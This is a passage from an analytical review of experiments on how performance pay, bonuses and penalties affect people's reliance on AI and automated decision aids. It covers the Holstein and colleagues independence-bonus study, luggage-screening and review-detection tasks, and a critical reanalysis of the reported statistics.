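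The quality of the aid matters too, because a person with the same habit can rely too much on one aid and too little on another. Suppose someone who is 84.1% accurate alone always requires odds of three to one before overriding the aid. With a 60% accurate aid she scores 83.3%, slightly worse than with no aid. With a 96% accurate aid she scores 92.9%, three points below what the aid would score alone. An employer would be right to pay her a bonus for overriding the first aid, but would have to reverse it after switching to the second, even though her behaviour hadn't changed.

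## What happened when experiments paid people to override or to decide for themselves?

No published experiment seems to have paid people just for agreeing with an aid, or just for overriding it, in a yes-or-no detection task. Researchers usually measure agreement rather than pay for it. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), for instance, varied the payoffs for participants' predictions and counted how often those predictions matched the algorithm's. The contingent cutoff model's predictions about bonuses for agreement, override and correct override are therefore untested.

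A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Participants would judge cases alone and then with an aid of known accuracy, earning 10 cents per right answer. Some groups would get 4 cents extra for agreeing with the aid, and others for overriding it. The experimenter would have to measure how often people override the aid, as well as their accuracy. In the worked example, where the person alone is right 69.1% of the time and the aid 80%, an ideal user overrides the aid about 61 times in 1,000 cases. The agreement bonus should cut that to about 11, and the override bonus should raise it to about 216. But the agreement bonus would lower accuracy by less than a percentage point, which even a large experiment could miss, so an experimenter who compared only accuracy might conclude that the bonus did nothing.

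The nearest thing to such a test is the experiment by Holstein and colleagues on the independence bonus.

### Deferring to a less accurate AI to save effort

In Holstein and colleagues' model, a person sees an AI's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case herself. P_AI is the chance that the AI is right about this case, and P_H is the chance that she would be right if she solved it. Solving it takes effort worth λ. The model has separate symbols for the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, but her choice depends on them only through their sum, Δ, which is the value of being right.

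If she solves the case, she gains (P_H − P_AI) × Δ on average through better accuracy and loses λ in effort. She therefore accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/Δ

Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one earns nothing, and she would give up 1 cent to avoid the effort of solving a case. Then λ/Δ is 0.1, and if she would be right 80% of the time on her own, she accepts the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. With a 75% accurate AI, accepting earns her 7.5 cents on average, while solving the case herself earns 8 cents, or 7 after subtracting the value of her effort.

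Holstein and colleagues call such deference overreliance. That label makes sense for an employer who values a right answer at more than 10 cents or doesn't take the worker's effort into account. If a right answer were worth only 10 cents to everyone involved, the extra effort would be a waste.

The independence bonus, θ, is worth θ × P_H to her on average, because she collects it only when she is right. The rule becomes

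P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/Δ

When θ equals λ/P_H, the average bonus exactly offsets her effort, so the last term is zero and she accepts the AI's answer only if the AI is at least as accurate as she is. For the person who is right 80% of the time, this bonus is 1.25 cents. A larger bonus makes her refuse advice that is better than her own judgement. With a bonus of 4 cents, solving a case herself earns her an average of 0.8 × 14 − 1 = 10.2 cents after subtracting effort, more than the 10 cents she would get by accepting the answer of an AI that was never wrong.

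A flat bonus can't be right for every case, because P_H varies. If effort costs 1 cent, a 2-cent bonus is correct when she has an even chance of being right. When she would be right 90% of the time, the same bonus leads her to reject an AI that is right 97% of the time. When she would be right only 30% of the time, the bonus is too small, and she accepts answers from an AI that is right 27% of the time. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that employers can hardly observe effort or a person's accuracy, and that both differ between people and tasks.

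An employer could also raise the pay for accuracy, since a larger Δ shrinks λ/Δ, but reducing the gap from 10 percentage points to 2 would mean raising the pay from 10 cents per right answer to 50. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a registered trial, varies the penalty for a wrong answer in an object-counting task. It also asks participants how accurate they think they and the AI are, which is needed to check the rule for each person. Extra accuracy pay may not work as the model implies. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters with one form of AI assistance were right 72.4% of the time with an accuracy bonus and 73.3% without it, and the bonus did not appear to make them accept wrong advice less often.

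### Three ways to pay up to £1.80

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people online and assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. They saw each photograph with the AI's label, the AI's confidence in one of four bands, and any bonus on offer. They could accept the label or move to a second screen that showed the 16 categories but not the AI's label. They had five minutes for 30 photographs, so spending longer on one left less time for the others.

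The researchers chose the 30 photographs using labels that six people had given each one in an earlier study. On ten of them, the AI and people did about equally well. On another ten, the AI was right and people tended to be wrong, and on the last ten it was the other way round. Either the AI or people alone would get about half of the 30 right. A team that always used whichever was right could get 25.

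The researchers gave each scheme the same maximum payout of £1.80, on top of £1 for taking part. Wrong answers cost nothing. A right answer earned these amounts, in pence:

| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's label | Solved it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed bonus | 3 | 6 |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence below 50% | 3 | 9 |
| Targeted bonus, AI confidence 50% or higher | 3 | 3 |

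The targeted bonus (the researchers call it "dynamic") is meant to solve the problem with a flat bonus. An employer doesn't know P_H for each case, but a well-calibrated AI's reported confidence is close to P_AI, so the employer can offer the bonus on the cases where the AI is most likely to need help.

Both bonus schemes also halved the pay for a right answer that came from accepting the AI's label. In the model, this change alone would make people defer more because it doubles λ/Δ, so any drop in deference would have happened despite it.

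### More solving, and much of it matched the AI

People deferred less with either bonus. Participants accepted the AI's label 51% of the time when they earned money only for accuracy, 13% with the fixed bonus and 20% with the targeted one. The drops are large, at 1.6 and 1.3 standard deviations respectively.

The true drop was probably smaller than those averages suggest. The researchers gave more weight to participants whose acceptance rate they could estimate more precisely, and their formula treats rates near 0% or 100% as the most precise. Before extreme weights were capped, someone who accepted 1 label in 25 counted about six times as much as someone who accepted half. The averages therefore give too much weight to people who almost never accepted a label. The fixed-bonus group's average of 13% is lower than its rate for any of the three types of photograph, which would be impossible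 for an ordinary average. Weighting the three types equally gives acceptance rates of 48% for accuracy pay, 21% for the fixed bonus and 33% for the targeted bonus.

| | Accuracy only | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's label** | | | |
| AI right, people usually wrong | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| AI wrong, people usually right | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Both about equally good | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
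| **Final answer right** | | | |
| AI right, people usually wrong | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| AI wrong, people usually right | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Both about equally good | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

On the first type of photograph, both bonus groups scored higher than the accuracy-pay group, even though they accepted the AI's label much less often. This is odd because the AI's label is always right on these photographs, so accepting it less often should lower scores, especially on pictures that people find hard. When people chose to solve one of these photographs themselves, they were right only about 30% of the time under accuracy pay, compared with about 77% in the fixed-bonus group and 73% in the targeted group.

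Participants had already seen the AI's label on the first screen. With accuracy pay, someone who thought the label was right could accept it, so most of those who went on to solve the photograph disagreed with the AI and were usually wrong. With a bonus, someone who agreed with the label had a reason to go to the second screen and pick the same category there. Holstein and colleagues call this gaming. People chose to solve a photograph and then gave the AI's answer 17% of the time under accuracy pay, 45% with the fixed bonus and 32% with the targeted one.

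Some of these matches must be honest, because a person who solves a picture properly will often reach the same answer as the AI. But participants also described doing it on purpose. One said they would tend to solve the task themselves even if the AI was correct, "in order to receive the bonus".

Copying of this kind doesn't make decisions worse, because the person gives the same answer she would have given by accepting the label. The employer pays 6 pence for that answer instead of 3. So copying can't be why the fixed-bonus group scored slightly lower than the group with accuracy pay, although the researchers suggest it is. But because of copying, the drop in accepted labels overstates how much more independently people thought.

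The fixed bonus was also much too large for its purpose, which was to let participants earn about the same by solving everything as by accepting everything. Based on an earlier study, the researchers assumed that solving a photograph takes 20 seconds, so someone who solved every one would finish 15 in five minutes and get half of them right. At twice the pay per right answer, that person would earn as much as someone who accepted all 30 labels. But the fixed-bonus group completed 27 photographs on average while solving most of them. Solving everything at that pace, with half the answers right, earns about 81 pence, while accepting everything earns 45 pence. By the researchers' own formula, the bonus should have been about a ninth of the basic reward, but they set it equal to the basic reward. Copying is faster than solving, so the correct bonus may have been somewhat larger than a ninth,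 but it was still far smaller than the one they paid.

The targeted bonus seems to have changed behaviour even where it wasn't on offer. Participants in that group accepted 10% of labels when there was a bonus for solving the photograph and 45% when there was none. Holstein and colleagues take this as evidence that people adapted to the bonus case by case. But the photographs without a bonus were those where the AI was fairly confident, and the model predicts that this group would accept those labels more readily than the accuracy-pay group did. On photographs where the AI was right and people usually weren't, most of which presumably had high AI confidence, the targeted-bonus group instead accepted 52% of labels, compared with 73% in the accuracy-pay group. People may have got into the habit of solving, or taken the frequent bonus notices as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to solve.

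The effect of the bonus money is hard to separate from the effect of the message announcing it. Participants in the bonus groups saw a blue message about the bonus next to the photograph, while those paid for accuracy saw no message. A fourth group shown a message without a bonus, such as "check this one yourself", would have separated the two effects.

### Did the bonuses make people more accurate?

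People were right 64.3% of the time with accuracy pay, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report *p* below 0.001 for both differences from accuracy pay, and conclude that the fixed bonus hurt performance and the targeted one improved it.

Those *p*-values are hard to believe. The two reported differences are 0.10 and 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations gives a *t* statistic of about 0.55, and chance alone would produce one at least that large more than half the time. The researchers report a *t* of 6.0, which would fit groups of about 7,000 people. The precision weights in each group add up to roughly that number, so the calculation may have used the sum of the weights as the number of people. The overall drop in accepted labels is still clearly significant under the same check.

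The targeted bonus had its most encouraging result on photographs where the AI was wrong and people were usually right. The bonus was meant to raise accuracy on these photographs, and accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points. But at the reported effect size of 0.25 standard deviations, an ordinary test with 60 people per group gives a *p*-value of about 0.17. The improvement may well be real, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

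Even the size of the overall gain is unclear. It is 1 point in the headline averages but almost 4 points when the three types of photograph are averaged equally, because equal averaging changes how the precision weights combine.

Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on photographs with a bonus (from 52.4% to 53.7%) and by 1.0 point on the others (from 78.6% to 79.6%). Because only the first increase was significant, Holstein and colleagues also argue that the gain came from directing effort to the right cases rather than from greater motivation in general. But the two increases are too similar to show that the bonus worked only where it was offered.

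These percentages leave out the photographs that participants never reached. On average, participants completed 25.4 of the 30 with accuracy pay, 26.9 with the fixed bonus and 23.6 with the targeted bonus. Multiplying by accuracy gives about 16.3, 17.0 and 15.4 right answers per person. The targeted bonus produced the fewest right answers despite having the best accuracy, while the fixed bonus, which supposedly hurt performance, produced the most. Accepting all 30 labels without looking would have given about 15. These differences are also small and could be chance, but an employer with a queue of cases would care more about the number of right answers than about the percentages.

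The targeted bonus may slow people down because it makes the task more tiring. Participants paid this way rated the task 0.4 points more mentally demanding than those under accuracy pay, whose average rating was about 4.2. The researchers estimate that this difference explains about a quarter of the drop in completed photographs relative to accuracy pay, though the drop itself could be due to chance.

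Results from the accuracy-pay group only partly support the premise that people rely too much on the AI. When the AI was wrong and people were usually right, participants accepted its label 22% of the time. They were right on about 64% of the photographs of this kind that they solved themselves, so solving all of them equally well would have raised their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. When the AI was right and people were usually wrong, participants rejected its label 27% of the time, which lowered their accuracy by about 19 points. They therefore lost at least as much accuracy by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice, and a bonus for solving more cases alone addresses only the second problem.

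### What carries over to a detection task

The experiment doesn't show what a bonus for disagreeing would do. Participants earned the independence bonus by choosing the second screen and answering correctly, and they often did so while agreeing with the AI. Neither a plain override bonus nor a correct-override bonus would have paid them for agreeing.

Because the task had 16 categories, a person could correctly reject the AI's answer and still choose a wrong one, which can't happen in a yes-or-no task. The ordinary d′ for yes-or-no decisions also doesn't apply directly to results with 16 categories, and Holstein and colleagues don't report one. We also can't work out whether the bonus moved anyone's cutoffs after "signal" and "no signal", because the AI never gave those answers.

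Copying would be harder to notice in a detection task. If their errors are independent, a person who is right 84% of the time and an aid that is right 93% of the time will give the same answer in about 79% of cases, even when the person never looks at the aid's output. An employer who saw a screener choose "solve" and then match the aid four times out of five would therefore have no reason to suspect her of copying.

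People also had unusually many chances to correct the AI in this experiment. The AI was right on 67.5% of the full test set but on only half of the photographs people saw. Ten of those photographs, a third of the total, were ones the AI got wrong and people could usually get right. When the person is right 84% of the time and the aid 93%, the aid is wrong and the person right in only about 6% of cases. Paying people to solve more cases themselves can therefore improve decisions much less when the aid is good, and it is more likely to make them overrule correct answers.

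The model also differs in assuming that a person who solves a case herself ignores the AI. In a detection task, she can examine the case and still give the aid's answer its proper weight. Looking then raises her accuracy from the aid's alone to what the two can reach together. In the worked example, that is a rise from 80% to 81.4%, which is worth 0.14 cents per case at 10 cents per right answer. If the effort of looking outweighs that gain, she will copy the aid.

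The best argument for an independence bonus may be that it could get her to look. If looking costs her 1 cent, she needs a bonus of about 1.06 cents for each case she solves herself and gets right. Over 1,000 cases, the employer would spend about $8.60 on bonuses and get about 14 more right answers, at roughly 60 cents each. That is worth paying to avoid a missed tumour, but not a mislabelled photograph. The calculation assumes that she weighs her own evidence correctly. If she underuses the aid, as people in *Leaving money on the table* did, she might look harder and then overrule it too often.

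Holstein and colleagues suggest medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as promising uses, because heavy caseloads make effort burdensome and employers in these fields log decisions and can often check them later. But the employer would need to know whether the person did the work. This was unclear even in an experiment where participants had to press a separate button.

### Planners who could overrule an algorithm from the start

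Another experiment, reported in *Incentive Contracts and the Timing to Introduce Flexibility on Employee Learning* by Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong, tested whether people learn a task better when they can overrule an algorithm. The 161 participants did a series of online tasks, according to the University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024). They played a production manager who had to decide how much to make without knowing demand, according to *AI made better with a human touch*, an interview with Ma in the human resources magazine HRD. Making too much lowered profit, and making too little meant missing out on some.

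In one experiment, an algorithm recommended a quantity. One group could override it from the start, while the other had to follow it for the first half of the experiment. The researchers also compared piece-rate pay, which depends on results, with a flat wage. If they divided the participants evenly among the four combinations, each had about 40 people.

Participants who could override the algorithm from the beginning learned much more than those who had to wait. Combining this early control with piece-rate pay worked best. Neither account includes the pay rates or effect sizes, so it is unclear how much better the combination was or whether the extra learning led to much extra profit.

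The incentive seems to have been ordinary performance pay, although HRD describes it as something participants could earn by improving the algorithm's decision, which sounds like a bonus for correct overrides. Ma himself says the incentive motivated people to set production near the optimal level, which they could presumably do by keeping a good recommendation as well as by changing a bad one. The study therefore compares the effects of *allowing* overrides early and late, and doesn't test a reward for making them.

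It is still relevant to agreement bonuses because a rule that forbids overriding has the same immediate effect as an agreement bonus larger than Δ. The models of such bonuses assume that the person's ability stays fixed. If people learn a task partly by trying out their own decisions, a large agreement bonus could also leave them less able to spot the algorithm's errors after the employer withdraws the bonus.

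Ma suggests a different reason for the slower learning. People who could see that the algorithm was imperfect but couldn't do anything about it were bothered, and this distracted them from learning the main task. If so, an agreement bonus might do less damage, because a person who notices an error can still correct it if she is willing to give up the money. An experiment could distinguish the explanations by paying one group to follow the algorithm, forcing another to follow it, and then testing how well both do without it.

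## Do higher stakes, penalties or a different pay formula change how people use advice?

An employer who doesn't want to reward agreement or disagreement can still change how she pays for accuracy. She could pay more for finding a bomb than for clearing a harmless bag, deduct money for errors, or give a prize to the most accurate screeners. In the contingent cutoff model, the best cutoffs depend only on the payoff ratio U, so multiplying every payment by ten or describing the same payments as losses instead of gains doesn't change them. So if higher stakes do change how people use an aid, either they are looking harder at the evidence or they weren't using the aid as well as they could when less money depended on it.

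### Points for hits and points off for misses

*The Impact of Performance Incentives During Training on Transfer of Learning* (Brennan, Madhavan and colleagues, 2009) tested pay that favours one kind of error. The 130 participants searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons, without an automated aid. One bag in five held a weapon. Participants trained on 360 images and the next day screened 180 more, which contained weapons they hadn't seen before, such as sharp pieces of glass. They earned $15 plus a bonus of up to $7 that depended on their points.

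| Group | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection | Hit rate, day 2 | False-alarm rate, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for hits | +350 | −50 | −24 | +1 | 61% | 60% |
| Penalised for misses | +50 | −350 | −24 | +1 | 56% | 27% |
| Equal points | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 51% | 20% |
| No points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48% | 23% |

The first two schemes create the same incentives. In both, a hit is worth 400 points more than a miss and a correct rejection 25 points more than a false alarm, so the formula for the best cutoff gives a β of 0.25 either way. The only difference is that the penalised group gets 300 points less for every bag with a weapon in it, whatever they answer. Yet the group rewarded for hits raised more than twice as many false alarms, and its hit rate was not significantly higher. The d′ calculated from these averages is 0.76 for the penalised group and almost zero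 for the rewarded one.

Brennan and colleagues conclude that penalties had a stronger effect than rewards. Their statistical tests seem to include only 78 of the 130 participants, or about 16 per group, and false-alarm rates varied enormously within the rewarded group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A fifth group had no points and trained without being shown the weapons in advance. It did best, with 66% hits and 12% false alarms, but it differed from the other groups in both training and pay.

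Neither unequal scheme changed people's decisions as much as the points warranted. Under the miss-penalty scheme, an ideal screener with a d′ of 0.8 would have sent on 98% of the bags with weapons and 91% of the harmless ones. Someone who sent on every bag would lose an average of 9 points per bag, while someone with the penalised group's actual rates would lose about 30. The researchers count this group's restraint in its favour. An airport would probably agree, but that would mean it didn't consider a miss 16 times as bad as a false alarm, as the points implied.

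The wording of instructions may also affect how people use an aid. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan in which people supervised a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. People told to minimise misses and false alarms went along with the aid's silence more than people told to maximise hits and correct rejections, although the two goals are equivalent. No money depended on either instruction. Participants also couldn't do the task without the aid, so they had little evidence of their own to weigh against it.

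### Do people favour an aid with the same bias?

Paying more for hits could also create a hidden incentive to agree with an aid. Suppose people who are eager to answer "signal" trust an aid that raises many alarms, because its answers seem similar to their own, and distrust one that rarely raises any. Changing the points for a miss would then work like a bonus for agreeing with the first aid and for overriding the second.

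Earlier studies had suggested that people neglect an aid prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses. One explanation was that people prefer an aid whose bias matches their own. Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tested this in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, using a simulated baggage screening task. They used a point system to make participants cautious, liberal or neutral about answering "target present". Participants then worked alone or with an aid prone to either false alarms or misses.

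The match made no difference. Participants gave "target present" answers faster with the miss-prone aid, whatever bias the points had encouraged. Neither accuracy nor response times showed that the aid's false alarms were generally more harmful than its misses. The original asymmetry didn't reappear, so there was less of an effect to explain than the experiment's designers expected. A single null result also can't exclude a weak preference. Still, the result suggests that an employer can set the pay for hits and misses according to what those outcomes cost, without changing how much people trust a particular aid.

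Changing the penalties will change how often people agree with an aid, even if they keep giving its advice the right weight. For example, a person with a d′ of 1 might use one of two aids, each with a d′ of 1.68, when half of all cases are signals. One aid has a low threshold for reporting a signal, so it catches 91% of signals and raises false alarms on 37% of noise. The other has a high threshold, with rates of 63% and 9%. If every right answer pays the same, the contingent cutoff model predicts that an ideal user will agree with either aid 90% of the time. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, she will agree with the low-threshold aid 94% of the time and the high-threshold aid only 69% of the time. She still gives both aids the right weight, but she now answers "signal" in many cases where the high-threshold aid doesn't report one. A manager who saw only the two agreement rates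 could think she distrusted that aid.

### Performance pay and good advice

For a long time, research suggested that paying for accuracy makes people use advice less. An early abstract by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, cites experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990) in which financial incentives undermined the benefit of an algorithm. People paid for results seemed to hurt their performance by putting effort into their own judgement and relying less on the algorithm.

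The full study, *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Almost 1,500 people, most of them in their twenties, estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Each received either a fixed payment, pay based on their own accuracy, or pay based on a tournament against others. A third worked alone. The rest made a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate and then gave a final one. Half of those who saw the algorithm's estimate read in the instructions that it also drew on the judgement of five human experts.

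This isn't a detection task, and the measure is different too. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person scores 0 for ignoring the advice and 1 for adopting it. The algorithm was so much more accurate than the participants that the best prediction of the true price put about 94% of the weight on its estimate, so participants were nearly always right to give it more weight.

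Greiner and colleagues report that performance pay and tournament pay both led people to spend more time on the task and rely more on the advice. Among people who had the algorithm but not the human experts, performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.14 on the first apartment and by 0.09 on the last five. The tournament raised it by 0.07 on the last five.

People on performance pay took longer and gave the algorithm's advice more weight, but these seem to be separate effects. On the first apartment, they spent 24 seconds longer than people on fixed pay. By the last five apartments, that difference had shrunk to under 4 seconds and could have been chance, while the difference in weight lasted. Nearly all of the extra time went into people's initial estimates, before they saw the advice, and didn't make those estimates measurably better. So people paid for accuracy did waste effort on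 their own judgement, as in the older experiments, but they also gave more weight to the algorithm's answer afterwards.

The gain in accuracy was small. Having advice lowered the average error by more than 20 units of price, while incentive pay mostly produced no statistically significant improvement in the final estimates of people who had advice. In a simulation where everyone gave the advice the average weight for their group, performance pay lowered the error by about 1.5 units. People's first guesses and their willingness to change them varied so much that a gain of that size would be hard to detect in the real estimates.

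Mentioning the human experts also led people on fixed pay to give the advice more weight, but it made little difference to people on performance pay. This fits the idea that people on fixed pay have little reason to overcome a dislike of algorithms, while people who lose money on a wrong estimate use the better number whatever its source. Performance pay also seemed to affect overconfident people less (0.08, compared with 0.15 for the others), as one would expect if they already believed their own estimates were best, but that difference could be due to chance.

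### A bonus that shrinks with every error

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested a pay scheme meant to exploit *loss aversion*, people's tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Online workers judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and answered again. One group got a fixed payment. The other started with a potential bonus that shrank with each wrong answer. Each error took 80 cents off a $2 bonus on eight "high-stakes" reviews and 10 cents off a $1 bonus on eight "low-stakes" reviews.

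Haduong and Smith counted how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Compared with fixed pay, the high-stakes reviews led people to switch to a correct answer slightly more often and didn't change how often they kept one. The low-stakes reviews led people to keep a correct answer slightly less often. The researchers conclude that pressure made people use the advice more appropriately.

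That is a generous reading of very small effects. The significant differences have rank-biserial correlations of about 0.02, where 0 means the groups overlap completely and 1 means they don't overlap at all. With 85 people, an effect that small would normally be far from significant, so the test presumably treated each person's many decisions as independent. Overall, people with the shrinking bonus changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% under fixed pay. Neither group was more accurate than a coin flip, at 49% and 48% respectively.

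Anyone would have struggled to gain much from the advice, because the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although it was right on 86% of the full test set. If people can't tell genuine reviews from fake ones, they can't tell which half of the advice to follow, and switching to the AI's answer more often won't make them more accurate.

The "high" stakes were also lower than they look. Three errors wiped out the $2 bonus, and further errors cost nothing. Someone guessing on eight reviews makes at least three errors 86% of the time. Averaged over the possible results on the other seven reviews, a guesser gained only about 12 cents by getting one more right, compared with 10 cents in the "low" condition. Participants got no feedback and may not have realised this, but if an employer copied the scheme for difficult work, most workers would lose the whole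 bonus and have no more money at stake.

No group was offered the same bonus as a gain, so we can't tell from this experiment whether describing it as a loss mattered. In a second experiment, with 76 other workers, the AI highlighted the words its verdict was based on. The improvement in correct switching was no longer significant, and on the low-stakes reviews, people with the shrinking bonus again resisted bad advice less often than people on fixed pay.

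### Penalties when the advice is bad

Penalties had a clearer effect in experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, each with over 800 participants, some people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The others had no money at stake.

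In the two experiments where people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, the stakes reduced requests from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and from 5.3 to 4.5. Accuracy among people with access to the AI rose from 10% to 17% in the first experiment and from 11% to 16% in the second. In the third, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and accuracy still rose from 7% to 14%, so at least part of the improvement must have come from people rejecting advice they had already seen.

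The stakes did much less to make people admit they didn't know. With a penalty equal to the reward, answering pays only if one is more than 50% sure. In the first of these experiments, people with the AI and money at stake declined only 2% of questions, though they were right only 17% of the time, and they lost an average of about 6 cents per question. Yet they rated their confidence at 74 out of 100. Someone with a 74% chance of being right would gain an average of almost 5 cents by answering, so from their point of view the penalty gave them no reason to decline.

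When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI advice declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 2% without stakes. People without the AI declined 41% of the time under the same pay scheme. An employer who wants staff to refer uncertain cases to a colleague would therefore need more than a 10-cent fine to offset the effect of showing them an answer.

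### A prize for the most accurate

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 annotators check greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each annotator saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure attached. Everyone earned £1.95, and half could win another £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%.

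The prize had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how often people caught errors. The study was large enough to detect a two-point difference in accuracy between other groups, so a substantial effect is unlikely. But the prize was worth only 7.5 pence on average, or about a penny per scored table, and each table took most of a minute. It also gave people no reason to try harder if they thought they had no chance of reaching the top 10%.

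Annotators' ability also limited how many errors they caught. They caught 82% of errors in which the AI had mixed up digits, but only 31% of those that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules on which emissions to count. More money would help with the second kind only if it got people to study the rules.

Another part of the same experiment comes closer to an agreement bonus. Some annotators had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Agreeing saved the first group work, and they disagreed less often than the second. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's characteristics.

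One would expect this from a small agreement bonus, which mostly affects decisions where the person is nearly indifferent. It also means many employers already reward agreement without intending to. If a screener can accept the aid's answer with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the form penalizes every override, whether or not the override is correct.

Accuracy depended more on annotators' attitudes to AI than on their pay. Those who had been sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate because they let fewer errors through. But the experiment favoured sceptics, since someone who rejected all seven figures without looking would have been right on 57% of them. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same scepticism might well have lowered accuracy.

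### More effort or more weight?

| Study | Task | Pay compared | Quality of the advice | Change in use of advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greiner and colleagues | Pricing apartments | Fixed pay against performance pay or a tournament | Much better than people | More weight on advice | Little or none |
| Haduong and Smith | Spotting fake reviews | Fixed pay against a shrinking bonus | Right half the time | Slightly more switching | None |
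| Marcoccia and colleagues | Recalling film details | Nothing at stake against 10 cents won or lost | Nearly always wrong | Fewer requests for advice | Up 5–7 points |
| Beck and colleagues | Checking emissions figures | Fixed pay against a prize for the top 10% | Wrong in four of seven cases | None | None |

For both apartments and films, money moved people towards the answers that would earn them more, although this meant relying more on the advice in one case and less in the other. The main advantage of higher pay for accuracy over a bonus for agreeing or disagreeing is that it doesn't favour either. But it can only help if people have some idea of whether the advice is good. In the fake-review task they had no way to find out, and switching more often gained them nothing.

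Other experiments also link higher stakes to less acceptance of bad advice. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people over-relied on an AI less when they could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly. In the researchers' view, over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. This matches the rule in Holstein and colleagues' model, where effort matters relatively less when Δ is larger.

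In *Human-AI Complementarity*, an accuracy bonus shrank the benefit of AI assistance, and raters' extra effort seems to have replaced some of the AI's help. On cases that the AI got wrong, unassisted raters were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it, although the bonus didn't raise their overall accuracy. A smaller benefit from an aid doesn't necessarily mean that people are using it worse, because the aid has less to add when they already do better on difficult cases by themselves.

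None of the experiments in the table measured both people's own d′ and their cutoff separation. Measuring both would show whether people put in more effort or changed how much weight they gave the aid. The difference matters because a person with better evidence of her own should override the aid more often, and her employer might mistake this for distrust.

Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, looked more closely at whether incentives get people to use both sources. Participants made quick judgements of length with a reliable but imperfect aid. The researchers analysed response times with *systems factorial technology*, a method for working out how people process two sources of information. In its general form, the experimenter makes each source either fast or slow to process and records S(t), the share of responses that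 people haven't yet given after time t. The four combinations give the *survivor interaction contrast*:

SIC(t) = [S(both slow) − S(first slow, second fast)] − [S(first fast, second slow) − S(both fast)]

If a person uses only one source on each trial, slowing the other has no effect on that trial. Slowing one source then has the same effect whether the other is fast or slow, so the contrast is zero at every t. If the person waits for both sources, or processes them side by side, the contrast takes other shapes.

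Kneeland and Houpt found that people considered the aid and their own evidence one at a time and stopped after the first. This was true in every condition, including those with performance incentives. A further analysis suggested that people used both sources over the session, so they may have alternated between them.

If people alternate between their own judgment and the aid's, paying more for accuracy might get them to choose the better source more often, but, as with the coin-flip strategy, they could never do better than that source alone. The finding supports the idea that people defer to an aid at random instead of shifting their cutoffs, at least when they have to answer fast. People with more time may combine the two sources.

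One trial should help to separate effort from the weight people give advice. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* has a planned sample of 400 people, who earn 25 cents for a correct count of objects and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for a wrong one. The software records separately whether people look at the AI's recommendation and whether they click to adopt it. The AI is right two times in three, so following it earns about 4 cents per task on average even with the largest penalty. The registry lists the trial as ongoing, with no results.

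### How often researchers report what they paid

If pay can alter the weight people give advice, it matters how participants were paid in the hundreds of experiments on trust in AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with AI assistance. Only 52 mentioned any bonus. Eight didn't report pay, and the remaining 37 or so described only a basic payment, which participants would receive however carelessly they answered.

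Researchers rarely explained the amounts they paid and mostly set them by rule of thumb. Where schemes included penalties, only a couple of papers based the design on earlier research. Twelve of the 97 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and five discussed how researchers had told participants about the pay. In one case, researchers told participants that at least the top half would get a bonus, then gave it to everyone.

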